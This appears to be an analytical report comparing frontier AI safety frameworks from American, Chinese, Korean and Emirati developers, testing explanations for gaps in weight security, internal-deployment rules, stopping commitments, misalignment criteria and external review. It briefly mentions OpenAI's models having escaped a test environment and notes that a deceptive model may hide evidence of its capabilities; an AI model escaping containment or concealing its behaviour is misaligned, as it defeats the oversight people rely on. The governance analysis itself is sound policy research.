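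Some of the most open skepticism about loss-of-control risks comes from Western companies. Cohere explicitly excludes autonomy and self-replication from its framework, arguing that research on these dangers lacks mature methods and clear accounts of how harm would occur. The Future of Life Institute says that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay frontier risk and sometimes dismiss it. It gave Meta, xAI and Mistral an F for existential safety, meaning preparation for extreme risks from future AI, and gave the same grade to all three Chinese companies it graded.

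There is less evidence from the Gulf and South Korea, and most of it comes from the companies' own frameworks. When METR listed the threats covered by the twelve frameworks in December 2025, only Google DeepMind, xAI and Naver had a category called misalignment or loss of control, though Magic and Microsoft had related categories for autonomy. Naver therefore named the danger when most American companies did not. Lasting Korean disbelief in this danger would not explain why Naver included it in 2024. Naver dropped it in 2026 and has not given a reason, but its managers may have changed their minds.

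G42 apparently left out autonomous AI partly because of doubts about measuring it, which is closer to Cohere's objection about methods than to a view that the danger isn't real. Stelling and colleagues scored only G42, Anthropic and OpenAI above 10% for explaining why they had excluded particular risks.

Surveys add little so far. The Future of Life Institute sent 35 questions to the nine companies in its Index. Z.ai answered, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not. The questions concern practices, such as internal deployment and outside testing, rather than beliefs about risk. The Index's panel credited Z.ai with some measures against threats from models it uses internally. Z.ai's later framework leaves this subject out, so the omission does not mean that Z.ai has no such measures. The Index covered no Gulf or Korean companies.

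The Index also criticises Z.ai for "deferring entirely to government guidance" on existential safety, but it uses the same sentence for Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the criticism is weak evidence of what any one of these companies believes.

Views on open weights do seem to differ. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai), argued in July 2026 that AI security comes from openness, not barriers. A developer who believes this has less reason to write elaborate rules for keeping weights secret. But a month later Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 on security grounds, so the company did not follow its founder's general preference for openness in every case.

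### Whether state rules fill the gaps

External review provides the clearest support for this explanation. Chinese officials already check many public AI services before launch, and DeepSeek and the signatories of the industry pledge promise little outside review of their own. But Google, Meta and OpenAI also promise little, even though they face no such official check, so official checks can be at most one reason for the Chinese gap.

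The explanation fits internal use much less well. China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt models that the public never uses, so neither the law nor the company documents cover internal use. More recent ethics rules may partly cover it. On 2 April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued final measures requiring companies to set up AI ethics committees that review projects in advance (AI Safety in China). A committee could question a plan to give a new model access to the company's code. But in December, DeepSeek gave its committee a role in approving releases without publishing a rule for its own staff's use of models.

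State rules are at best a partial substitute for weight-security tiers, because China's graded security scheme does not depend on what a model can do. On misalignment, the official framework describes the danger in detail but is only advisory. DeepSeek wrote its own criteria, which fits the prediction that companies will write rules where the law sets none. But the signatories of the 2024 pledge faced the same gap in the law and promised only research.

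South Korea's AI Basic Act does not support this explanation either, because it shaped what Naver added in version 2.0 but did not replace what the company removed.

In the United States and Europe, companies seem to have added provisions to their frameworks because of laws. Stelling and colleagues point out that California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. The state also requires the framework to cover internal use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote for these rules, includes a risk tier for loss of control. OpenAI's older, voluntary Preparedness Framework does not.

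A legal duty therefore seems to explain the gap in internal-deployment rules better than substitution does. The companies that have these rules operate under a law that requires them to address the subject publicly, while no comparable duty is apparent in the Chinese or Korean rules. The law is unlikely to be the only cause, since Meta and OpenAI have the same duty but only partial rules in their main frameworks. Anthropic and Google also use their models heavily in their own research, which gives them practical reasons to worry about sabotage.

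Regulation may also help explain why Chinese companies were slow to publish frameworks. They file records with a regulator before launching a service, whereas California requires a public document. The Future of Life Institute thought the ratings of its three Chinese companies largely reflected China's regulatory environment. It also gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese rules so that they would not penalise companies simply for working under a different system. But regulation cannot fully explain the delay, since Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, before California had such a law, and Zhipu promised one in Seoul.

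State rules could replace more company commitments in future. TC260, the body that writes China's AI security standards, set up a dedicated AI Safety Working Group in early 2026, which may speed up national standards. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn official guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. If those standards covered models during development, a short company document would be better evidence than it is now that state rules were substituting for company commitments.

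### Whether the gaps come from immature policies

Meta's first framework and G42's both covered only cyberattacks and biological or chemical dangers, and neither addressed loss of control. Both had all nine of METR's elements, and SaferAI scored them similarly, at 21% for Meta and 24% for G42. Meta has since revised its framework and added detailed criteria for loss of control, whereas G42 has not published a second edition. G42's lack of loss-of-control criteria therefore looks much like the gap in Meta's first edition, and it need not mean that an Emirati company sees the danger differently.

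Google also moved in the predicted direction. It treated misalignment as exploratory before giving it a tracked level in April 2026, and the Future of Life Institute credits Google's updates with adding coverage of manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment. China's industry has gone from pledging to study uncontrollable AI to having at least one company policy with red lines, but no Chinese company has yet revised a full framework of its own.

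The methods, like the companies, are immature. Stelling and colleagues found that measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" across the twelve frameworks, and that companies usually described research directions instead. A threshold for deception is harder to write than one for help with a biological weapon, because a deceptive model may hide the evidence. A developer writing its first framework could reasonably begin with the dangers it knows how to test for, as G42 and Meta did.

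But immaturity is a very poor explanation for the gap in stopping commitments, because companies have often weakened these commitments when revising their frameworks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Naver loosened or removed theirs in 2025 and 2026. xAI's draft included specific capability thresholds, but its final version in August 2025 did not. According to Stelling and colleagues, the company's Grok 4 model had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

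The Future of Life Institute also lists Google and Meta among the companies that have weakened their promises to pause, although the evidence is less clear for Meta. If the industry's older frameworks are losing firm promises to stop, a Korean or Chinese company will not necessarily add such promises as its policy matures, and may learn from American companies to avoid them.

Revisions haven't steadily improved misalignment criteria either. Naver removed loss of control from its framework in the same year that Google and Meta strengthened their coverage. When the Chinese industry revised its pledge in July 2025, it made the text slightly more specific about misuse but dropped the reference to uncontrollable elements. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was in its second version by April 2025 and still left deception to research.

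For internal use, when a framework was published matters as well as which edition it is. G42 published its framework in February 2025, when few companies had written such rules. Naver, Z.ai and DeepSeek published theirs between July and December 2026, after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment or shortly before that became public. By then they had examples from Google and Anthropic to copy, so a lack of examples can't explain the gaps in their frameworks. Immaturity still could, because all three documents were either new or almost completely rewritten.

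Experience only partly explains the differences in external review, since a young company with good advisers can evidently write a firmer clause than an experienced one. G42 promised annual outside audits in the first edition of its framework, while Google and Meta have revised theirs and still leave outside involvement to their own discretion.

### Open weights and distance from the frontier

Open release should mainly affect weight-security tiers, because a developer gains less from elaborate protection if it plans to publish the weights anyway. This explanation fits the Chinese documents reasonably well, since Z.ai's framework has no protection against theft and DeepSeek promises protection without grading it. It fits South Korea less well, because Naver's version 2.0 also leaves out weight security but concerns services the company runs for its users. Meta has published the weights of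 many of its models but still has two grades of protection, so open release does not rule out tiers.

Chinese developers cannot justify weak stopping commitments by pointing to open weights, and the documents suggest that they know this. DeepSeek and Z.ai both put their clearest conditions on the decision to publish weights. That decision matters because, in tests by NIST, the US standards agency, GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models used for comparison.

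Government policy has allowed open release to continue. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have expected since January 2025 that Beijing would force a more closed approach, yet the releases have continued. Version 2.0 of the Governance Framework did warn that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, though Sheehan and Singer found its proposed response unsatisfying. Jamestown's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says Beijing may introduce rules that vary with the risk.

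Such rules would help test the open-weight explanation. If Beijing required developers to keep their most capable models closed but let them release weaker ones openly, theft would matter much more for the closed models. If open release had been the main reason for the gap, Chinese developers should soon start to publish graded protections for those models' weights. If they did not, immature security policies or a general reluctance to publish such details would be a better explanation.

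A broader explanation is that the companies with fewer provisions are further from the frontier. A company whose models can't do much harm has less reason to write detailed rules, and the Seoul commitments apply only to models that match the most advanced ones. Cohere, Magic and Naver, which have the three lowest scores in SaferAI's table, don't make the most capable models. In April 2026, DeepSeek was outside the top ten on a public leaderboard that the Future of Life Institute used to help choose companies.

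The timing in China also fits this explanation, since developers seem to have become more specific about release as their models became more dangerous. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that Chinese open-weight models had narrowed the gap with leading closed models to less than a year in some cases, as China Daily reported. By August, Axios was describing Chinese models as closing in on American ones in their ability to find and exploit security flaws. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 that month, and the two Chinese documents written for or by individual developers followed in November and December.

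Two companies do not fit this pattern. G42 was well behind the frontier but wrote one of the more complete frameworks, probably because it had expert help and wanted to work with American partners. xAI was much closer to the frontier, but its framework had only six of METR's elements, and the Index panel gave the company a D.

Distance from the frontier also affects stopping commitments differently from the other provisions, because a leading developer gives up far more by promising to pause than a developer far behind it does. This would explain why G42 has kept a commitment without an exception for competitors, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have kept more discretion. As Chinese companies catch up, they may therefore add criteria for dangerous models but become less willing to promise to stop.

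### Whether twelve documents are enough

One objection is that twelve documents are too few to separate so many causes. For example, only two of the twelve count as "present" for internal-deployment rules, and both are American. There are 66 ways to choose two documents from twelve, and six of those pairs are drawn entirely from the four American documents. If country made no difference, the chance that both would be American would therefore be 6 in 66, or about 9%.

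| Provision | US documents with it | Other documents with it | Chance of at least this many US documents if country made no difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight-security tiers | 4 of 4 | 1 of 8 | 1% |
| Internal-deployment rules | 2 of 4 | 0 of 8 | 9% |
| Stopping commitment | 4 of 4 | 5 of 8 | 25% |
| Misalignment criteria | 3 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 27% |
| External review | 1 of 4 | 2 of 8 | 75% |

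Only the gap in weight-security tiers would be very unlikely to arise by chance. If Samsung and the Shanghai framework are left out because their entries are "not applicable" and "unsettled", that probability rises to about 2%, which is still low. The gap in internal-deployment rules is suggestive, and the other three gaps could easily arise by chance.

Even these figures overstate the strength of the evidence, because the documents are not independent. The three Chinese documents with misalignment criteria all take their red lines from the Shanghai framework, so their developers did not reach the same conclusion separately, and Naver appears twice. The four American documents were also not chosen at random, and adding Amazon, xAI, Magic and Nvidia would probably narrow some of the gaps.

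The objection therefore holds for estimates of how much each cause contributes, but a single clear case can rule out a claim that a cause always applies or is necessary. DeepSeek's criteria for deception show that a Chinese company can treat loss of control as a reason to withhold a model. G42's audit clause shows that a company can promise outside review without first spending years on revisions. Cohere explicitly excludes autonomy, so doubts about it are not confined to non-Western companies.

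Changes within one company also help test the explanations, because its country and much of its culture stay the same. Korean attitudes in general cannot explain why Naver removed loss of control from its framework unless those attitudes also shifted between 2024 and 2026. Similarly, Meta's earlier omission of loss of control did not reflect a fixed American view, since Meta later added it.

Immaturity and distance from the frontier are the hardest causes to separate, because companies with younger policies usually also have weaker models. The next edition of G42's framework would help separate the two causes. If G42 added misalignment criteria while its models were still well behind the frontier, immaturity would look like the better explanation for the original gap. Distance would look like the better explanation if G42 added the criteria only after its models had become much more capable.
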